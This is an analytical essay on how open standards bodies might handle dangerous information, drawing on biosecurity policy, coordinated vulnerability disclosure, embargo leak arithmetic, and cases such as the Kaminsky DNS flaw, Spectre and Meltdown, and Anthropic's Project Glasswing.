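By the time the NSABB saw the H5N1 papers, the researchers had already made the viruses. The board concluded that somebody should look for dangerous research much earlier. The US policy of March 2012 took this approach for dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to review the research they funded on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, looking for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a pathogen more transmissible. If they found a risk, they could change the experiment, ask the researchers to redact their results, classify the work or stop funding it. Later policies gave universities more of the reviewing and added rules for potential pandemic pathogens.

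The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all of these rules in July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a proposal might fall under the ban, the researchers and their institution must assess its risks and benefits, and an independent review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers whose funded work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours.

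The policy explicitly counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society, but its rules on publication are mild. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. The main safeguard is to keep federally funded researchers from producing the dangerous result. Privately funded research remains a gap, which the government says it needs new legislation to close.

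*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that some infectious-disease experts fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, the ban would be a harmful case of wrongful restriction. It would also be harder to reverse than withholding a paper, because the government would have no results to release from experiments that nobody did.

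The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research covers AI only in part. Researchers may still design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country or institution on a list of concern. The rules apply once they propose to make such an agent. The White House's science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban hazardous uses of AI. A computer design may itself be the information that needs protecting, so a rule that focuses on laboratory work can apply too late.

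An AI standards group could borrow the idea of early review by deciding how to handle a test's results before anyone runs the test. It could not borrow the ban, because canceling a gain-of-function experiment prevents the modified virus from being created, while a model may still have a dangerous capability even if testers cancel the evaluation.

### Graded levels for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes applying controls even earlier, to the data used to train AI models. It notes that the developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and that the models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. The paper proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, which has no restrictions.

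| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None, beyond optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as the ability to jump between species, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accreditation of users' identities |
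| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | How variants become more dangerous than known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

The levels avoid an all-or-nothing choice, but they assume that a model needs data about what a virus does in order to learn dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues admit this may be wrong. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce and spread. If future models can learn much more from sequences, the levels would put the strictest controls on the wrong data.

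The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, because researchers then need to share data quickly. A version of it also appeared in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the plan but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. The first days of an outbreak are a good test of the exception, because officials may not yet know that the outbreak is major, and a few days' delay matters most then.

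### Whether AI is like software

Computer security researchers have long argued that publishing flaws makes everyone safer, and many AI researchers adopted their arguments. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics replied in the same terms, arguing that attackers could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study it.

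Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy is misleading. A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then carry the patch to most users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. In terms of the worked example, *f* and *q* are both high, so publication tends to favour defenders.

Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits rather than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove. Software might detect a fake voice, but using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Publication may also tell defenders little that is new, because they are often large technology companies with their own AI researchers.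 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

They wrote in 2020, when the main worry was fake text and speech. The older analogy works well for the software flaws that AI models now also find, but it does not imply that the working group should publish the elicitation method that led a model to a flaw. The method may find flaws in many other programs that the patch does not repair. The rule can therefore lead to opposite decisions about a flaw and the method that found it.

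### Risk beyond what is already available

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether developers should publish the weights of AI models, but its reasoning applies to other information too. It argues for counting only the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as web search. A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if anyone can find the same information online. In the worked example, the marginal risk comes from the rise from *q* to *p*, which is close to zero if attackers almost certainly have the method already.

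Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. Researchers should specify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then give evidence of any added danger, assess how easily society could defend itself against that danger, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They say the studies did not by themselves show an increased risk from open models, though they were not necessarily wrong.

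In their two examples, they judged the marginal risk from using open models to find software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made these much easier to produce and the harm had already happened. The cybersecurity finding is now out of date, which shows why any estimate of marginal risk should state when it was made. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for vulnerabilities with open models, but that was before models like Kimi K3.

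Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of. Another difficulty is that small additions accumulate. If ten groups each publish one useful piece of an attack, they may together publish the whole attack, even though each can truthfully say that it added little to what was already public.

Shevlane and Dafoe try to prevent this by excluding from the decision the common excuses that somebody else will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only a little to earlier ones. Researchers would instead ask what decision they want the whole field to make. Both approaches account for what attackers could discover for themselves. The main disagreement is that Shevlane and Dafoe do not let researchers treat one another's publications as given.

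Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the better one for a standards group when the material is new, because others will copy what the group does. But Kapoor and colleagues are right to demand evidence. Without it, members could justify withholding almost anything by imagining a clever enough attacker, and a company might use the same argument to hide an embarrassing test result.

### Who should judge

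The Congressional Research Service noted in the H5N1 case that there was no universally accepted way to estimate the numbers. Experts could therefore reach different but equally valid conclusions, which is a reason to consult many kinds of expert. But reviewers cannot judge how much a detail would help an attacker without seeing it, and each additional reviewer is another person who could leak it or have it stolen from them.

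The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of reviewers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret. With 22 reviewers, as at the WHO meeting, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>22</sup>, or about 20%. With 200, roughly the number of registered participants in Europe's AI standards committee, it is about 87%, and posting the secret to a public mailing list discloses it immediately.

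A small group is safer but may have a narrow outlook. The 22 participants in the WHO meeting included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). These people understood the work best but also had reasons to want it published. Seton Hall University's *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* asked whether later meetings would hear from people who thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and how a more diverse group would reach a decision.

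Bloomfield and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest in American research oversight, where the National Institutes of Health has often both funded the science and supervised it. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body.

Under their plan, the board would write general rules, researchers would classify their own data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classifications. An open standards group could divide the work similarly. It could debate in public which categories of information to restrict, then let the few people who hold a particular detail decide which category it belongs to, so that most members would never need to see it.

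Restricting information by category works only if the categories are clear. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier policies as too vague for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment. Yet they define their own levels with the same phrase, and rely on the future board to replace it with specific virus families and quantities of data. The 2026 US policy instead replaces a list of pathogens with a general assessment of risk. People can apply a list without knowing much about the restricted information, but the list will miss dangers that its writers did not foresee. A general assessment can catch new dangers, but reviewers need the details of the information to make it.

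Reviewers who have seen the details can still explain their reasoning to everyone else. The new US review body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. In 2012 the NSABB published its vote and the arguments of both sides. Outsiders could see that the members disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, but they could not check who was right until *Science* published the paper.

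## Delaying publication until a fix is ready

An AI standards group that learns of a dangerous detail can delay publishing it until a fix is ready, rather than publish it at once or withhold it for good. Computer security mostly relies on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a weakness first tells those who can fix it and tells the public later. Until then, those who know of the weakness keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The worked example of the server attack assumed that 80% of operators would install a fix in time. An embargo makes this more likely, because the software's makers can write the fix before attackers read about the weakness. However, every server stays exposed while they work, and most operators do not know it.

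### From report to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw in software that dozens of companies build into their products normally reports it to whoever maintains the software. If nobody answers, or if she cannot work out which products contain the flaw, she can turn to a coordinator, which puts her in touch with the vendors (the companies and projects that have to fix it). The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

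CERT/CC's staff check the report and may decline it, for instance because the flaw is minor or they have no time. If they accept it, they contact the vendors and start planning a public notice. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the notice normally appears 45 days after the report, even if no vendor has a patch. The vendors use that time to confirm the flaw and to write and test a fix. They can also send a statement, which CERT/CC will publish even if it contradicts CERT/CC's own assessment.

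During the embargo, CERT/CC decides who else to tell, generally choosing people it trusts who can help with the solution. These may include vendors whose products are unaffected, outside experts, sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. Everyone else learns of the flaw when the notice is published. An engineer at a small company can read every message on an IETF list without knowing anybody there, but she will hear of an embargoed flaw early only if the coordinator already knows and trusts her company.

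The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives vulnerability reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs the flaw in between. Both mainly address one finder dealing with one vendor, according to *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. FIRST wrote its guidelines for flaws that affect many vendors at once. It advises vendors to find out in advance whose components they use and who uses theirs, and to agree on one lead coordinator. It also warns that a vendor who publishes a fix can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products. Vendors therefore have a reason to publish together, so the slowest can delay the rest. FIRST recommends a "reasonable embargo period" but does not say how long that is.

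The guidelines came out of joint work with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had run a multistakeholder process on software vulnerabilities. So a multistakeholder process can help write the rules for embargoes, because the rules contain no dangerous details. IETF participants declined to help write such rules in 2002.

### Why finders set deadlines

A finder who promises to wait for a fix, however long it takes, gives the vendor little reason to hurry. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded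 faster to severe flaws, and more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT/CC. The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw that became public early. The data are also from the early 2000s, when vendors had less practice at patching.

Publishing a flaw can lead to attacks even when a patch comes with it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then declined. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed.

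AI has made it much faster to work out a flaw from its patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, previously gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains why the team dropped the extra 30 days in November. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. It now publishes the details on day 90, even if the vendor patched the flaw on day 47 or never patched it.

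Figures on exploitation point the same way, though less dramatically. The security company VulnCheck counted 432 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2025. Attackers had used 32% of them on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue, up from about 24% in 2024. These percentages exclude the majority of flaws, which attackers never use. But when attackers were already using a flaw before it was published, an embargo would have kept the information only from defenders.

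Anthropic's models find flaws in other organisations' software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, because different models are more and more likely to find the same bugs. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will hold back the full technical details for 30 days, down from 45. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Google's Project Zero sets out a slower reduction.

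| Organisation | Ordinary deadline | If attackers already use the flaw | If a repair takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually sooner | Later, for example if a standard has to change |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days | Exceptions are rare: five in 12 years |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | Agreed with the vendor, for example if an RFC has to change |

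CERT/CC argues that a deadline shorter than 45 days "won't realistically help", since large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. Vendors told Project Zero they feared that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some vendors would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered hopeless. Silvanovich and her colleagues are therefore shortening the period in stages. The exceptions for standards matter most to a body like the IETF, because protocol flaws take so long to repair.

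Since July 2025, Project Zero has also listed each report publicly within about a week of the start of the embargo, giving the vendor, the product, the date and the deadline but no technical details (Willis, 2025). A recent entry in its *Reporting Transparency* (2026) shows that the team reported an issue in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Attackers can learn roughly where to look from such an entry, though in this case the area is very large. Anyone can also use the list to check whether the team keeps to its own timetable. An open body could publish the same kind of list for anything it agreed to hold back.

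### The arithmetic of secrecy

The sum that gave the risk of a leak among individual reviewers also works for organisations. If each of *n* organisations leaks the secret during the embargo with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for 10 organisations and 63% for 100. In its guidance for people running embargoes, CERT/CC also says that leaks are more likely when more organisations are involved and when the embargo is longer.

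An embargo can also fail through rediscovery, the independent finding of a weakness that someone else already knows and keeps secret. If this happens during the embargo with probability *r*, the chance that the secret gets out one way or the other is

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Older estimates of *r* vary widely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They used the records of a private group that collected exploits for flaws unknown to the public. Outsiders had publicly disclosed under 1% of the flaws after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year, and a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and in the Android phone system. They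 estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second finder within a year, and that 20% of Android flaws had one within 90 days.

Ablon and Bogart could not see flaws that another government or criminal group had also found and kept secret, so their figure is probably too low. Herr and his colleagues studied popular products for which companies pay rewards, where many people search the same code. Both estimates predate AI models that can find flaws. The table therefore includes an invented figure of 50%, with *p* still at 1%.

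| Chance of rediscovery during the embargo | Chance the secret gets out: 10 organisations | 100 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, close to the RAND estimate for 90 days | 10% | 64% |
| 20%, the 2017 estimate for Android over 90 days | 28% | 71% |
| 50%, invented | 55% | 82% |

Telling few organisations is the best protection when rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, even a tiny group cannot keep the secret for long, and releasing a fix quickly protects better. If leaks and rediscoveries arrive at a steady rate, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the 28% in the table to about 10%. This supports the new deadlines, provided that vendors can prepare fixes in a third of the time.

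The formula wrongly assumes that all these events are independent. If 100 organisations store the secret on one shared system that has a 1% chance of being broken into, and that is the only way it can leak, the risk of a leak is 1%, not 63%. On the other hand, people may be less careful with a secret that they know 99 other organisations share. A rumour also makes rediscovery more likely, because people learn from it that there is something to find. The formula also counts every rediscovery as a failure, although a well-meaning second finder may join the embargo.

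### The Kaminsky flaw

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to send people to fake websites by attacking the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. When a DNS server needs an address, it sends a query containing a random number from 0 to 65,535 and accepts the first answer that repeats the number. An attacker can send forged answers and hope that one contains the right number. Engineers had thought this impractical, because after a wrong guess the server stored the true answer, often for hours, and sent no new query for that name in the meantime. Kaminsky avoided this wait by making the server look up names that nobody had used before, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. He could guess again immediately, and a successful forgery could redirect all of example.com.

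On 31 March, 16 engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a repair. They decided that servers would send each question from a random port, one of tens of thousands of numbered channels on a computer. An attacker would have to guess the port as well, which raised the number of combinations to as many as 4 billion. Random ports make every kind of forgery harder, so the repair revealed little about Kaminsky's trick.

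The main vendors released their patches together on 8 July, after the flaw had stayed secret for 99 days. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave a talk on 6 August, to give operators a month to install the patches. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher outside the group, published a nearly correct guess. A security company that Kaminsky had briefed then posted the full explanation by accident. It soon removed the post, but others had copied it, and working attack code appeared two days later. Kaminsky said at the time that about half of the servers people tested through his website were still vulnerable.

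The group kept the details secret while nobody else knew the flaw existed, but they became public 13 days after the group announced it. Until July, the group did not include most DNS operators or most of the researchers who might have helped. Some of them had already solved the problem. Daniel Bernstein's DNS software, for example, had used random ports for years. An IETF working group was also drafting advice to use random ports, which became an RFC in January 2009. The working group could write this advice on a public list because the fix did not reveal the attack. An open body can do the same whenever a general defence exists.

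### Spectre and Meltdown

The embargo on two flaws in computer processors, Spectre and Meltdown, went less smoothly. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and carries them out in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its short-term memory. Attackers could use these traces to read passwords and other secrets from other programs. Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months later. Silvanovich lists both flaws among the exceptions to Project Zero's deadline.

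Several people found the flaws independently before that date. Paul Kocher, an independent researcher, found Spectre, and teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus found Meltdown. They reported the flaws and kept them secret, so rediscovery did not end the embargo.

Linux developers work largely in public, so repairing their system gave the secret away. They had to separate the operating system's memory from that of ordinary programs, and they could not hide the patch or fully explain it. Outsiders began to ask why the developers were adopting it unusually fast when it made computers slower. In late December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why his company's processors did not need the patch, which strongly hinted at the cause. On 2 January the technology site The Register reported that Intel's processors had a serious flaw. The companies published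 the next day, six days earlier than planned, ending a 216-day embargo.

Intel had told neither CERT/CC nor the US government's own computer emergency team. CERT/CC's first notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon withdrew that advice. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws from the news. According to *Intel Warned Chinese Companies of Chip Flaws Before U.S. Government*, in The Wall Street Journal (2018), some large Chinese customers knew before American officials did. Intel said it had told only companies that could help protect users. That is a sensible way to limit how many people know, but it favours big customers over everyone else who runs the same processors. Seven months was also not enough time to finish the work. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing some of its updates because they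 made computers restart unexpectedly.

The hypothetical working group would face the same problem as the Linux developers. It could ask a few members to keep a flaw secret, but it would still have to discuss and approve the fix in public, and experienced readers would wonder why the standard suddenly needed a change.

### Project Glasswing

AI models now find so many software flaws that an embargo may end long before anyone has time to write the fixes. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The launch partners were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and ten large American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic applied an embargo to a whole capability by keeping the model from the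 public while giving defenders a head start, on the assumption that other developers would soon have models as good.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Experts checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical.

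The repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It gave several reasons for the low number, including that the 90 days had only begun and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

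Later counts of fixes differ. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used Anthropic's public ledger, which recorded 37,966 findings on 2 November. Of these, 7,349 had individual entries, and only 217 entries were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported Anthropic's higher figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects.

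The ledger is probably incomplete. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches while its ledger showed 202. VulnCheck also sells information about vulnerabilities, so it is not an entirely neutral critic. But even by the higher figure, maintainers have patched only about 12% of the flaws, compared with 14% of the serious ones in May.

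The ledger also contains some evidence of rediscovery. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November, which is 4% of all findings but 23% of those with individual entries. VulnCheck infers that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. That is plausible, and Garrity had already found 18 flaws that somebody patched before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, and some duplicates may be flaws that its own models reported twice.

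VulnCheck found attacks on only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. It concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but an effective embargo would also result in few attacks.

These numbers make the 30-day deadline look risky for volunteer projects. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that have been patched. The company is already holding serious reports that are more than 90 days old, and has given their maintainers 30 more days before it publishes. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic offers maintainers suggested patches and promises to agree on a pace before sending large batches. That may help more than the deadline, since maintainers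 who cannot keep up with the reports will not work faster under threat of publication.

### Delaying news of an AI capability

Project Glasswing was one company's decision. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) had proposed a permanent system that would cover other dangers as well. They interviewed 66 experts and adapted the process for reporting software flaws to AI capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety, many of which also have defensive uses. Whoever found such a capability, whether the developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would decide how serious the report was and pass it to defenders, such as government agencies, other AI developers, cloud companies or firms that make DNA to order.

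In their example, a developer discovers halfway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result while the developer tightens security around the model. Over the following months, officials and the developer use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later a hostile country has a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

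O'Brien and colleagues say that delaying publication works only if attackers either do not know the capability exists or have no access to a model that has it. An embargo helps keep them from learning of the capability, and securing the model's weights helps keep them from getting the model. Both protections can fail through a leak or theft, or because another developer trains an equally capable model. If that developer publishes the weights, neither condition holds for long.

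The proposal also faces legal and commercial obstacles. Developers worry that officials will leak their trade secrets and that sharing test results with competitors might break antitrust law. An independent researcher may have nowhere to send a report. O'Brien and colleagues also complain that nobody has set deadlines for reporting. They built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report some test results to the government, but the next administration revoked that order in January 2025. The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 revives part of the idea, though its classified process is very different from an open body's.

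The example goes well because the danger comes from software flaws, which operators can patch. For most other capabilities, it is harder to say what would count as a fix. If a developer restricts a model on its own servers, the capability is still in the weights, so the fix lasts only as long as the restriction. If the weights are public, the fix has to be made outside the model, for example by strengthening whatever the model could attack.

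Delaying publication only partly helps with an elicitation method. Developers can train their models to resist the method, so the working group has a reason to wait until the main developers have done so. But testers want a method that works, so the group then needs a new one, and the old one can still be used on any public model that responds to it.

A dangerous biological method has no patch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that make DNA could improve their screening of orders, and scientists could use a warning to start work on a vaccine. These measures would reduce the harm, but they may take years, and attackers could turn to a company that does not screen. The delay to the H5N1 papers in 2012 gave people useful time to think, but it did not make the published methods any safer.

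Before accepting an embargo, an open group could require the person requesting it to state publicly what the fix is, who is working on it and when they expect to finish, without revealing the dangerous detail. Someone reporting a flaw in a web server could do this in a few lines. If the information were a method of making a virus more transmissible, nobody could honestly give a date, and the group would know it was being asked to keep a secret indefinitely.

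## Small confidential groups inside or beside open bodies

Open bodies cannot discuss embargoed information on a public mailing list, so many rely on a small confidential group. The group's rules are public, its members study the sensitive details in private, and they publish at least some of their conclusions.

In the hypothetical working group, 15 people might see the test items and elicitation methods. They would check whether the tests measure what the draft standard says they should, and report the result to the public list. The working group would still decide what goes into the standard.

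A small confidential group cannot always sit inside an open body. The IETF bans confidential contributions, so members of a group inside it could not share anything they had promised to keep secret. The group would have to be a separate organisation and send the IETF only material that can be made public. An ISO committee could more easily set up a group internally because it already keeps its papers private.

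### What the rules have to settle

The group needs a mandate that defines which information it may hold and whether it can act or only advise. It also needs rules on who may join, who can remove a member, whom members may share information with, and what the group must report to the public. Its secrecy needs a time limit.

Many security groups base their handling rules on the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that British officials devised in the early 2000s and FIRST now maintains. The sender labels a document to show how far the recipient may pass it on.

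| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR, formerly TLP:WHITE | Anyone |

TLP labels have no legal force of their own and no expiry date, and they depend on the sender already trusting the recipient. They also restrict who may see the information, but not what those people do with it. A company could obey TLP:AMBER and still use news of a rival's weakness to plan its own products.

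### Four groups that handle security problems

| Group | Members | Time limit | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA panel, for mobile standards | Experts from 19 companies (May 2024) | 90 days by default | The companies' names, credited researchers and some results |
| ICANN's security committee | A few dozen experts | No general limit | Its reports, including dissents |
| Linux distributors' list | 21 Linux distributions | 14 days | Each flaw, and how long it stayed secret |
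| Conficker Working Group, 2009 | Security firms, domain registries, researchers, ICANN | None | A website with advice, and a later review |

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, has since 2017 run a programme for reporting flaws in the open standards that mobile networks share. Under its rules (GSMA, 2020), a researcher who reports a flaw should get a first answer within ten working days. A panel of experts then studies the flaw, sometimes with outside specialists who sign a personal non-disclosure agreement. Members agree to record which of their colleagues have seen it. The GSMA cannot change other organisations' standards, so if a standard is at fault, the panel sends the responsible body the information needed to fix it.

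Panel members serve for two years and may reapply. Under its rules, the panel aims for members from a range of regions and normally no more than two from one employer. Members sit as individual experts and do not represent their employers, according to GSMA (2025). But only people who work for the GSMA's members and associates can apply, and all 19 employers that GSMA (2024) listed were companies. They included Huawei and ZTE as well as AT&T and T-Mobile US. A closed group can therefore work across a geopolitical divide, even if its American members have to be careful about export rules.

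The programme's clearest success concerns GPRS, an early system for mobile data. Researchers found that GEA-1, one of its ciphers, had a 64-bit key but only about 40 bits of strength. The standards had barred GEA-1 from new phones since 2013, yet some recent phones still supported it. By GSMA's own account, the industry removed the weak GPRS ciphers from devices before the researchers published, and added a test to keep them out of new ones. The body that writes the mobile standards then updated them within a week of publication, a process that usually takes months. The public ban had apparently failed because nobody was checking phones for the cipher, and the confidential group got such a check added.

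By June 2025 the panel had considered more than 100 reports and formally acknowledged 53. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was right not to acknowledge the others, because its monthly reports go only to the panel and GSMA staff.

ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) only advises, on the security of the internet's naming and address systems (ICANN, 2018). ICANN's board appoints its members for three-year terms, can reappoint them any number of times, and can remove them (ICANNWiki). Much of the committee's discussion is private, and it first held an open session at one of its annual workshops in 2024 (Mohan, 2024). But it publishes its reports, which disclose members' interests and record any dissents.

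The committee handled a security flaw well in early 2013, when ICANN was about to create hundreds of new domain endings. Companies called certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, had been issuing certificates for names that worked only inside private networks. If ICANN made the ending of one of those names public, anyone with an old certificate for the name could impersonate a real website that used it. The committee alerted ICANN's staff, who warned the certificate authorities privately. Within weeks, the authorities agreed through their forum to stop issuing such certificates and revoke existing ones as ICANN approved each new ending. The committee published its report afterward, in March.

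The Linux distributors' list has the shortest time limit and the best public record. Its members package Linux for users and need a few days to prepare a fix before attackers read about the flaw. Openwall hosts the list, and its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 21 members, including Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu. An applicant needs at least a year's record of fixing flaws within ten days of publication, and someone the community already knows must vouch for the applicant.

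Anyone can join the public-list discussion of an application for linux-distros membership. In *linux-distros list membership application*, Linderud (2023) replied to a participant who argued that no community project can obey an embargo without a way to keep its work private. Debian and Gentoo are community projects and members of the list, so community projects can evidently obey embargoes.

Members treat what they receive as TLP:AMBER with tighter limits. They may tell only colleagues working on the fix, and may not tell customers or quietly ship the fix early. An embargo can last at most 14 days, though less than 7 is preferred. The person who reported the flaw must then publish enough detail for everyone else to fix it, but may hold back a working exploit for up to 30 more days.

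Volunteers publish the dates for every report, so outsiders can see when the list breaks its own rules. Openwall counted 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days and a maximum of 57.7, for a report that was dismissed as "AI slop" in the eventual public notice. Some other delays are less serious than they look. For example, one flaw was public elsewhere after 6 days, although the required notice took 26. The workload is growing quickly, with 91 reports in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 44 in a similar count for the same months of 2025.

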